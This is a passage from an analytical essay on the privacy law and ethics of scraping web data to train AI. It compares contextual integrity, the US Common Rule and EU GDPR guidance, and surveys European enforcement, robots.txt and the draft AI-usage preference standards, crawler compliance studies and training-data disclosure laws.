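Two assessors using contextual integrity could disagree about Reddit because they describe its context differently. One might call it "social media", where members expect strangers to read and repeat what they write, and the other "a divorce support group", where they don't. The narrower description seems better because members choose a community and follow its rules, but Reddit has a great many communities, and many of them mix jokes with confessions.

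Assessors could also disagree about what people expect. The company hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In a dispute between the two companies, a US appeals court saw "little evidence" that people with public LinkedIn profiles expected privacy in them. Yet over 20% of active users had chosen LinkedIn's "Do Not Broadcast" setting, according to court filings that Golumbia describes in Real Life. One assessor could conclude that a fifth of users care about privacy and the rest don't. Another could reply that hardly any users, whatever their setting, expect a stranger to tell their boss that they are job-hunting. A survey asking users whether they expect this could settle much of the disagreement.

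No survey would settle whether to judge CommonPool as a whole or item by item. An assessor could reject the entire dataset because it contains passports, or clear most of the images and remove the rest. The second approach avoids rejecting harmless images, such as photographs of toys, but it relies on filters, and the audit shows how much they miss. If a filter fails on only 0.1% of 12.8 billion items, 12.8 million get through.

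Ethics boards would also argue, mainly over what counts as "publicly available". *FAQs from Applicants*, archived guidance on the older version of the rule, explains that the phrase was meant for sources such as census data. It adds that human cells supplied to researchers by organisations generally don't qualify, because the general public cannot get them. By that reasoning, a bulk feed of Reddit posts available only to paying companies isn't publicly available, even though anyone can read each post. A board that accepted this would require review for the purchased feed but exempt a team that copied the same posts page by page.

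Login pages cause a similar problem. About 0.4% of CommonPool's entries, or some 50 million, point to a single site that now shows a login screen. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether the screen was there when CommonPool's makers collected the data, and the exemption may depend on that. OkCupid's semi-public answers raised the same problem. HHS could end most of these disputes by defining "publicly available" in a sentence or two, which would be much easier than finding out the norms of every community on Reddit.

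### Scores for workability

The table below scores both tests on the four requirements for a workable test. A 2 means the test meets the requirement, a 1 means it partly meets it, and a 0 means it fails. The scores are rough judgements based on these five cases.

| Requirement | Contextual integrity | Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answer | 1 | 2 |
| Same answer from different assessors | 1 | 1 |
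| Scale | 1 | 2 |
| Works before collection | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 7 |

Contextual integrity gives a clear answer for the volcano articles and Clearview, and a conditional one for the rest. Assessors would probably agree on those two cases and disagree about Reddit. The test can be applied to large amounts of data if somebody settles the norms for whole classes of communities or conversations, but it is hard to apply to images whose origins are no longer known. It works before collection when the parties know each other, as Reddit and its licensees do, but much less well when a crawler reaches an unknown page.

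The Common Rule nearly always leads to a definite instruction, and a developer could apply its exemption to an entire crawl by checking that each page opens without a login. It loses a point because review boards could disagree about Reddit feeds, face templates and whether a chatbot interacts with anyone on an investigator's behalf.

The Common Rule's high total comes mostly from the exemption, though, and the rule "use everything that is public" would score a perfect 8. Without the exemption, it would lose a point for scale, because a board would need to see samples from each class of site. But the board would also have to weigh the risks to the people in Clearview's photographs before anyone copied the photographs.

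## How European data protection law applies a similar test

European law has no exemption for public data like the one that decides most cases under the Common Rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable living person, even if she posted it publicly herself. It covers the thyroid patient's post despite her pseudonym, because the details in the post could identify her. The regulation also covers every kind of "processing", including storage and analysis, so a company that already holds people's posts cannot defend training on them by arguing that no information has moved. The duties fall mainly on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data.

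### Compatible purposes

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. The new purpose can differ from the old one. If the person hasn't consented to the change and no law provides for it, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider, among other things:

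1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns matters such as health or criminal convictions;
4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose the owner of the thyroid forum wants to train a chatbot on members' posts. If the chatbot will answer members' questions about the disorder, the reuse might be compatible, because the new purpose is close to the old one and the owner could remove towns and usernames first. If the owner wants to build a general writing assistant and sell it to businesses, the reuse probably isn't compatible, because the new purpose has almost no connection to the old one and the data is just as sensitive. The GDPR presumes that reuse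 for scientific research is compatible, as long as the researchers adopt suitable safeguards.

This test is harder to apply to an outside developer who scrapes the forum. The developer collects the posts for training from the start, so it could argue that it has no earlier purpose that training could conflict with. That argument would fail under contextual integrity, because members' norms apply to their stories regardless of who holds them. European regulators haven't settled the point. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, covers purpose limitation in one short paragraph of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and refers readers to an opinion it issued in 2024.

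The EDPB adopted those guidelines as a draft on July 7, 2026 and took comments until October 30. It had not published a final version by early December.

The draft applies to private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI or that train on a dataset someone else has scraped. It excludes companies' use of data from their own services. It also excludes data brokers who scrape and store data for others without intending to train models themselves, a description that seems to fit Common Crawl, though it is a non-profit. In comments announced on October 30, the US privacy group EPIC objected to excluding brokers. If brokers are outside the guidelines, they have less reason to follow the recommended steps before scraping, such as limiting what they collect and assessing the risks. The GDPR still applies to brokers, and developers have their own duties when they download brokers'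 data. But EPIC is right that advice on what to do before collecting data achieves little if it doesn't cover the organisations that collect it.

### Legitimate interest

A controller also needs one of six lawful bases for processing personal data. Consent is one, but the EDPB thinks scrapers most probably can't rely on it, since they have no relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them all. Posting something on an open page does not count as consent to scraping for a particular purpose, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file.

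Private developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

legitimate ∧ necessary ∧ ¬overridden

The developer, or someone else, must have a *legitimate* interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. If a developer hasn't decided what a general-purpose model is for, the EDPB recommends stating the broader objective, such as whether the model is commercial or for scientific research, and for internal or external use. That is easy to do, but "a commercial model for outside customers" is hardly more informative about what will happen to the thyroid post than "a general-purpose model" is.

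Processing is *necessary* if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would work equally well. Less intrusive methods might include scraping fewer sites, replacing names with codes or generating synthetic data. The original theory of contextual integrity has no such requirement, though Apthorpe has suggested adding one.

Finally, the person's interests, rights and freedoms must not *override* the developer's interest. The EDPB considers people's interest in controlling their own data, how sensitive that data is, the scale of the scraping and how hard it is to delete data from a trained model. A developer who would otherwise fail this step can try to pass it by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. For example, it could let people object before it collects their data, or remove duplicate passages so that the model memorises less.

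Most of these elements have a counterpart in Nissenbaum's theory:

| Element of the GDPR | Counterpart in contextual integrity |
|---|---|
| Link between old and new purposes | Purpose, if the assessor counts it as a parameter |
| Context of collection and relationship with the controller | The context, and the roles of subject, sender and recipient |
| Nature of the data | Information type |
| Consequences for the person | Interests and risks, in the first layer of evaluation |
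| Safeguards | Transmission principle, or a change to another parameter |
| Legitimate interest | What the recipient and others gain, also in the first layer |
| Necessity | None |
| Balancing test | The first layer, and the second layer's concern with rights and fairness |
| Reasonable expectations | The informational norm |

Expectations and norms are the least similar parts of the two tests. A norm belongs to a community, and an assessor looks for it before weighing anyone's interests. In the balancing test, expectations are one consideration among several, so a developer with a strong interest and good safeguards could in principle go ahead even if the reuse goes against them.

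At one end of the EDPB's range of examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. At the other end, the developer of a text generator generally can if it uses only open sources where people have "manifestly made the content public", respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

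The second developer is an idealized case. The thyroid patient arguably made her own diagnosis public, but her sister did not, and no crawler can sort a billion pages by who disclosed what. EPIC wants the EDPB to say more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal. The draft doesn't go that far, because it presents this combination of measures as sufficient without saying that a developer needs all of them. The most important thing the final version could clarify is how far an ordinary web crawl can fall short of these measures and still be legal.

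### What people can reasonably expect

The EDPB accepts that many people now know others may collect and reuse what they put online, but it denies that they can always expect this for every purpose and every kind of data. A developer should consider what sort of site it is scraping, how open the post was, what restrictions the site imposes, what relationship the person has with the developer, and who the person is (a child or a public figure, for instance). An article on an open blog is more public than a post that only approved followers can see. Telling people about the processing in a privacy notice does not by itself mean they should expect it. On this point, the EDPB agrees with Nissenbaum's criticism of notice and choice.

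The EDPB's examples are less demanding than the principle. In one, a person uploads data to an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible. The EDPB concludes that users can reasonably expect developers to scrape their data for AI. In the other, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA puzzles to keep scrapers out and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so users cannot reasonably expect developers to scrape it for that purpose.

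A warning does not settle what people can reasonably expect, though the first example implies that it does. If the thyroid forum's owner added a footer saying that AI companies may copy the site, members might well predict the copying and still regard it as a betrayal. The worry about resignation applies to the law here, although regulators can use the word "reasonable" to ask what people are entitled to expect as well as what they foresee.

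The law is also unclear about which date matters. The GDPR's preamble refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". The forum collected the woman's post in 2016, when she had no reason to think of language models, but a developer who scrapes it in 2026 is also collecting it. If the later date counts, scraping a post becomes easier to justify as the post gets older, although its author may have forgotten it or lost the password she would need to delete it.

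### Sites that refuse scrapers

Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits controllers to the personal data they need. The EDPB says this doesn't prohibit training on very large amounts of data, but developers should decide what to leave out before they start. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) lists six steps: considering synthetic data, defining precise criteria for what to collect, making an inventory of the data, filtering out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions, avoiding sites that by their nature hold data about children or other sensitive matters, and avoiding sites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures. During and after collection, developers should filter out strings with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and use synthetic data or remove identities where feasible.

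A site's refusal to allow scraping is therefore a reason to exclude it under minimisation, and it also makes scraping less likely to match people's expectations. The EDPB adds that the refusal affects expectations if people are aware of it. Developers may rely on this condition, since few members of a patient forum, for example, have ever looked at its robots.txt file.

The scraping company Zyte objects to giving these measures so much weight. In Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its chief legal officer, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argues that website owners use robots.txt to manage automated traffic and CAPTCHA to stop bots, and that neither can distinguish personal data from other data. The settings are also chosen by the platform, not by the people who post there. Someone might publish an essay because she wants it to spread, and the platform might then override her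 wish by adopting a policy against AI. Hinfey sees a tension between this and the EDPB's statement that having no robots.txt file is not consent. It is odd to treat a platform's refusal as its users' refusal when the lack of one doesn't count as their consent.

Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the observation about who controls the settings is correct. It matters most when a platform blocks every scraper and then sells the same posts under licence, as Reddit does. The block appears to protect users, but it may only protect the price the platform charges for the posts. Hinfey also warns of accidental monopolies.

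The asymmetry that Hinfey criticises is easier to defend than she allows. If a developer mistakes a platform's refusal for the users' own, it loses some text, which the users can publish elsewhere if they want it copied. Wrongly treating silence as permission may expose someone's illness, and the developer can't easily remove the information from the model afterwards. Developers can be cautious in doubtful cases without believing that robots.txt expresses each user's wishes. It would still be better if platforms let individual users choose, and if regulators gave little weight to a refusal that the platform waives for any buyer.

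### Health data and the people who never posted

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and certain other matters unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that the person herself has "manifestly" made public. The Common Rule exempts public data regardless of who published it, but the GDPR exception would cover at most the thyroid patient's own diagnosis, so her sister's remains protected.

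Developers cannot always tell that a page contains sensitive data until they have copied it. The EDPB draws on a 2019 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means checking results when someone complains about them. The EDPB thinks a developer may be able to use the same reasoning if its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, it collects sensitive data only incidentally, it can hardly know in advance what it will collect, and it takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

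Those measures apply at every stage of a model's development and use. The developer must filter before collection, delete any sensitive data it finds, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and monitor the chatbot's output after release. If a person plausibly complains that the dataset contains her health data, the developer should delete that data.

The comparison between AI developers and search engines is strained. Both copy the web in bulk, but a search company can remove a link in seconds, whereas the EDPB says personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. The draft doesn't specify which similarities matter, so developers have to work that out.

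The ruling probably doesn't help a developer who wants to use the thyroid forum. A developer who knows that a site is a patient forum can hardly call its health data incidental, and the EDPB advises leaving out sites that by their nature contain such data. The law thus gives a more definite and stricter answer than contextual integrity did. The forum owner's permission counted in the developer's favour under contextual integrity, but it isn't enough under Article 9, because the members' health data needs its own exception, such as explicit consent from each of them. If the forum is left out, future patients with the same disorder may get worse answers from chatbots, a drawback that the EDPB's draft doesn't discuss.

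### Telling people

The GDPR normally requires a controller to tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else. It allows an exception if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns companies not to invoke that exception routinely, and says they should weigh the effort against how not knowing would affect people. They should consider how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards exist.

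In one example, a developer collects 20 years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers. Contacting thousands or millions of authors would be disproportionate, so it may publish a notice instead. In another, a developer wants to fine-tune a model on two years of discussion by a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and e-mail addresses and must write to each of them.

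A public notice should describe the categories of data, the legal basis, the sources and the crawler. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the web addresses scraped and the dates of collection. The thyroid patient could use such a list to find out whether a developer had scraped her forum, but she would first have to know that the developer existed and think to check.

Each example is sensible, but together they favor developers who collect more data. A developer who scrapes one small forum has to contact its members, while one who scrapes a million forums can say that there are too many people to contact. The Belmont commission did not accept an investigator's inconvenience as a reason not to inform people. The EDPB partly addresses this problem by requiring anyone who uses the exception to add other protections, such as excluding pages that identify people directly.

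Developers also have a fair complaint. The EDPB admits that informing people is sometimes "objectively impossible" and that it is "not obvious" how a developer could account for a dataset whose contents it doesn't fully know, yet insists that the developer do so. Compliance may be impossible for an indiscriminate crawl. EPIC would presumably accept that conclusion and want the crawl stopped. A regulator who wants European developers to keep building large models will have to say how much of a dataset a developer can leave unexamined, perhaps by requiring audits of random samples like the one Hong and colleagues carried out on CommonPool.

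### Enforcement in Ireland

Under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop, a company deals mostly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. Many of the largest technology companies chose Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has considerable influence over AI training across Europe.

The DPC has used that influence mostly through negotiation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how the DPC persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause plans to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identities and filter output. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to suspend the processing permanently. The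 DPC has since opened new inquiries into X's use of personal data for AI training, according to Maples' *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in September 2026, describes the regulator's work on AI between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the DPC before launch, so that it can influence their design. Discussions about AI became significantly more frequent as generative AI developed. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC says it has secured significant improvements in compliance and expects more cases about AI agents.

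On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages. When a user connects an AI agent to her e-mail, the agent can also read what other people wrote to her, and those people probably don't know that it exists. The DPC called training on private communications "a serious intrusion" that breaches the GDPR, and the companies agreed not to do it. Several also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records, though talks on that continue. An assessor using contextual integrity would also object to training on the messages, for nearly the same reason: the senders wrote to the user, not to her software supplier.

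By negotiating with a company, a regulator can stop a practice before it starts, whereas an inquiry may take years and begin after the model is finished. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, and it produces no ruling that a smaller developer or a court could apply. The outcome also depends on how hard the regulator presses in private.

### The Italian fine

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models before training them, had not properly informed people, and had no system for checking users' ages. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision about the period when companies launched generative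 AI to the public.

The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante was not entitled to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. But the judge, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

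The judge accepted that first argument and so did not rule on OpenAI's other nine, including the one about the legal basis for training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) confirms that the court decided only jurisdiction, though the law firm thinks the practical effect amounts to a defeat on the merits. Early commentary by the Cross-Border Data Forum, written before the reasons were public, wrongly said the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. The Garante has taken the decision off its website, "temporarily" according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

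The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained lawfully, but it shows that a company can change its regulator during a case by opening an office. The Garante had more success with an emergency order in 2023 that temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks.

The rules may change before a court interprets them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the GDPR and other digital laws. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simplification but feared that the package would narrow the scope of data protection. In September 2026 an Irish proposal leaked while Ireland was chairing negotiations among the member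 states. *AI*, a post by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's group noyb, says the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warns that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game". Both descriptions come from an opponent, and the proposal is a negotiating text, not a law. But if legislators did decide the balancing test in advance in developers' favour, people's expectations, which are the GDPR's only counterpart to informational norms, would matter much less.

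### Individuals and contexts

The GDPR gives rights to individuals. The thyroid patient can object to a developer's processing for reasons of her own, even if every other forum member is content with it. Contextual integrity gives her no such right, because the norm belongs to the community. The law also covers data that no informational norm protects. For example, a museum's press release may name its curator so that anyone can call them. Scraping the release breaks no informational norm, but the developer still needs a lawful basis and must inform the curator or justify not doing so.

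In other cases the law covers less. The GDPR does not protect the dead, although some Instagram users interviewed by Gómez Ortega and colleagues objected strongly to training on pictures of dead relatives. It also stops applying once nobody can be identified from the data, so it does little to prevent the kind of group harm the Havasupai suffered.

The largest difference is in how the two tests treat harm to the forum itself. The EDPB recognises that mass scraping can lead people to censor themselves, but counts this as a harm to their freedom of expression. Suppose scraping drives away fifty of the forum's most experienced members, who each lose very little because they can talk to one another in a private group. A balancing test that adds up their individual losses might leave almost nothing to weigh against the developer's interest. The people worst off are patients diagnosed next year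 who find nobody on the forum to answer them. The developer has none of their data, so they have no claim under the GDPR. Nissenbaum's third layer does count their loss, because helping such patients is the forum's purpose.

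## Provenance records and opt-out signals, and what they cost developers

A developer who wanted to follow the thyroid forum's norms would first have to know that a passage came from the forum, and what its owner or members had asked of people who copy it. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and on what terms people shared it. Most pipelines lose much of this record when they strip menus and footers from web pages. Website owners, engineers and legislators have tried several ways of keeping the terms attached to the data. Each can express part of a transmission principle, but in most of them the terms are set by whoever runs the website rather than the person who wrote the post.

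### robots.txt line by line

Martijn Koster devised the robots.txt file in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned it into a formal internet standard. The site's owner places a plain text file at the top level of the site, where crawlers know to look for it. The thyroid forum's file might contain this:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
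Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/welcome.html
```

The first line names the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. In the second, the site's owner asks it to stay away from every address beginning with a slash, which means the whole site. The asterisk opens a group of rules for all crawlers that the file doesn't name. These crawlers should not fetch members' profiles but may fetch the welcome page, because a crawler follows the longest rule that matches an address. They may also fetch every discussion thread, since any address that no rule covers is allowed. Anthropic's ClaudeBot could therefore copy the whole discussion until the owner heard of the crawler and added a group for it.

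If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch anything, though European regulators don't treat the missing file as consent.

Robots.txt can express very little of what the five parameters of contextual integrity cover. Nissenbaum identifies recipients by their roles, but the file identifies them by name, so the owner cannot admit patients' charities and refuse makers of commercial products without listing each one. The owner can separate types of information only if they are at different addresses, with recipes in one folder and symptoms in another. The owner also cannot use the file to set a condition such as "remove the names first".

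The rules also cover only fetching. If the owner allows CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, a developer can later download the archive without reading the forum's file. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so an owner who wants to keep people out needs a login page. They also warn that listing a folder in the file publicly reveals that the folder exists.

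### Separating search from training

The forum's owner probably wants search engines to keep sending newly diagnosed patients to the site, but refusing AI training can make that harder. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a paper proposing a protocol for consent and payment. If the owner blocks such a bot to prevent training, the site may disappear from search results too.

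The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on this problem in January 2025 and hoped to finish by September. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains why the group missed that date. When it asked for final comments, several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. They compared letting publishers refuse "AI" to letting them refuse the Python programming language, and said that search engines use AI at many stages. The group then returned to its vocabulary for stating preferences and tried to describe purposes instead.

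The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use. *train-ai* covers using a page to change the parameters of a generative model. *ai-use* covers giving such a model a page as input when the user did not directly provide that page. *search* covers services that select pages and link to them, with excerpts but without summaries. An owner answers yes or no to each category, and any category the owner leaves out counts as unknown.

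Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe where the owner would put the answers: in robots.txt, or in a header that the server sends with each page. The forum's file could then read:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The owner lets any crawler fetch the posts but asks that no one train a generative model on them. This is an improvement because the signal accounts for purpose, as Datta and others wanted contextual integrity to do, and because it applies to companies the owner has never heard of.

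The definition of training leaves a large gap, however, because it excludes models that perform only non-generative tasks. An insurer could train a classifier to predict depression from the forum's posts without violating *train-ai=n*, although members would probably object to that more than to training a chatbot. The owner also can't use the vocabulary to admit university researchers while refusing companies. A crawler applies the preference it found when it fetched the page, so a preference the owner sets in 2026 doesn't affect a copy from 2016.

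Following the preferences is also voluntary. Keller and Thomson write that whoever receives them "has a choice whether to follow those preferences", and they leave any stronger duty to laws and contracts.

The standard is unfinished. At a March 2026 meeting, the IETF group heard that it had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, but the September draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. In early November, participants on the IETF mailing list were collecting unresolved issues for a meeting in San Francisco and voting on whether to meet again in February 2027.

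The draft lets more parties state preferences than robots.txt does. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server, which may be relaying someone else's wishes. Under the draft, several parties can state preferences about the same page, and if any of them refuses a use, that refusal prevails. The thyroid patient's refusal would therefore override her host's permission, if she had a way to state it.

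A forum member currently has almost no way to attach an AI opt-out to her own post because, as Illyes and Thomson point out, plain text has no standard place to embed one. The forum's owner could offer members a tick-box and send the answer in the page's header, but a header covers the whole page. If a thread contains posts by twenty people and one of them refuses, a crawler that respects the header has to skip the other nineteen too. Illyes and Thomson also mention registries, which are databases that link a piece of content to its owner's preference. A registry could handle individual posts, but somebody would have to verify that the person registering a refusal wrote the post, which is difficult on a forum full of pseudonyms.

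### Licences and dataset records

People write licences and terms of service in ordinary language, so these can state almost any condition. A forum's terms could allow research on thyroid disease and forbid everything else. Some Creative Commons licences, unlike Wikipedia's, rule out commercial use. The copyright holder grants the licence, and on a blog or an encyclopaedia that is usually the author. An open licence is therefore the only common signal that the writer usually chooses herself. However, it covers only her wording and not the facts she reveals about other people, such as her sister.

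A dataset maker can preserve whatever terms the source stated. A useful record would include the page's address, the date of capture, the preferences in force that day and any licence. Most of this takes little storage, but the well-known pipelines drop even a page's publication date. Keller and Thomson's draft would also have developers pass preferences on with the trained model, but the group has not decided whether to keep that section.

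| Method | Who usually speaks | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site owner | Which crawlers may fetch which addresses | Purpose, conditions and anyone who gets the copy later |
| Content-Usage (draft) | Site owner, though others could add a stricter preference | Yes or no to AI training, AI use and search | Commercial or academic use, classifiers, older copies |
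| Terms of service | Site owner | Almost any condition | A form that crawlers can read reliably |
| Open licence | Copyright holder, often the author | Credit, sharing alike, sometimes no commercial use | The privacy of people the text describes |
| Dataset record | Dataset maker | Origin, date and terms at capture | Anything the source never stated |

### The 2024 audit of web restrictions

Website owners began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. The best record of that change is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of training data. The researchers audited about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 in total after overlaps, and added 10,000 random domains from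 the 10.1 million that all three share. For each site, they collected monthly Wayback Machine copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They used software to classify the restrictions, and trained annotators recorded the type of site for all the large domains and 2,000 of the random ones.

Longpre and colleagues measured how much of each dataset's text came from domains whose robots.txt file completely barred at least one crawler belonging to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. The share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, with news sites leading the increase. Terms of service were stricter still, and about 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling. The researchers add, however,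 that most automatic crawlers ignore such terms.

A site that refused only OpenAI counted as restricted in these totals, so they are a poor guide to what any other company faced. Owners who had barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest domains. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. The gap between OpenAI and Meta probably arose because owners had heard of ChatGPT but did not know what Meta's crawler was called. It seems unlikely that so many trusted Meta with their text but not OpenAI.

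The owners of 4.5% of the sites had barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but had not barred ClaudeBot. A crawler that read those files literally would have copied everything, though a developer who cared about the owners' wishes would have understood that they wanted to keep Anthropic out.

### Restrictions and compliance since then

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports a later survey of robots.txt files, 64.1% of which contained only rules that apply to every crawler. Among the files that named particular crawlers, 19.9% named GPTBot, 14.7% ClaudeBot and 14.4% Google-Extended, the name owners can use to refuse to let Google train on their pages. Some owners name a crawler to allow it. *terms.txt* cites measurements by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, in which GPTBot was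 both the AI crawler that owners most often explicitly blocked and the one they most often explicitly allowed. Owners still single out AI crawlers for complete bans more often than any other kind, according to research summarised in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends on who runs it. Earlier research cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots in general, partly because some scrapers pretend to be well-known crawlers. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was using other names and changing its network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared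 crawler (*terms.txt*). *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that crawlers obey strict rules less often than lenient ones, which is especially discouraging for owners.

These results are consistent if the large developers' declared training crawlers mostly comply and various other scrapers often don't. A robots.txt file depends on crawlers identifying themselves accurately, and American law does not yet clearly require them to. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it as an AI agent.

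*Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that crawling triggered by user requests, as when someone asks a chatbot to look something up, grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. If a chatbot fetches the thyroid thread to answer a patient's question and links to it, that use resembles search more than training, and the forum's norms may well allow it. An owner who thinks only about training when opting out could unintentionally block this use too.

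Some site owners no longer make this choice themselves. By default, one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents on pages with advertisements for every new domain. If a thyroid patient's forum joined that network, the companies running the forum and the network would control the signal for her posts, and neither would have asked her.

### What developers must disclose

Owners use signals to communicate their wishes to developers, and disclosure laws require developers to tell the public what data they took. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training data. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form, which the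 Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

Developers must list the large public datasets they used and describe private ones, including licensed data. They must also say whether they trained on their own users' data, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. For scraped data, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary will include the crawlers' names, the collection period and a description of the content. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the most concrete requirement, a list of "the top 10% of all domain names", ranked by how much the developer scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5%.

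If a developer scraped 40 million domains, the list would contain four million names. An active patient forum with thousands of long posts might well appear, so its owner could learn that a company had trained on the site. A blog that one woman wrote for a few friends probably wouldn't. Neither the blogger nor a patient who posted on the forum would find out which pages the developer used, or whether it honoured the site's robots.txt file when it scraped the site. The Commission designed the summary largely for copyright holders deciding whether to sue or ask for payment, and a list of domains is more useful to them than to a patient.

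California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and whether it includes personal information. That last disclosure is of little use for models trained on a web crawl, because the answer is always yes. A developer can also comply without naming any website. Stricter rules would face the objection that a detailed list reveals trade secrets, since careful data selection is part of what makes some models better than others.

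The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an openly documented model, published a completed EU summary alongside it, as well as the tools for rebuilding its training data. Those tools make the summary almost redundant, whereas a summary from a secretive company may be the only information outsiders get.

Both laws apply after the developer has chosen the data. They can embarrass a company that trained on patient forums, which may influence what data it chooses next, but neither specifies which sites to leave out.

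### Models trained without the refused pages

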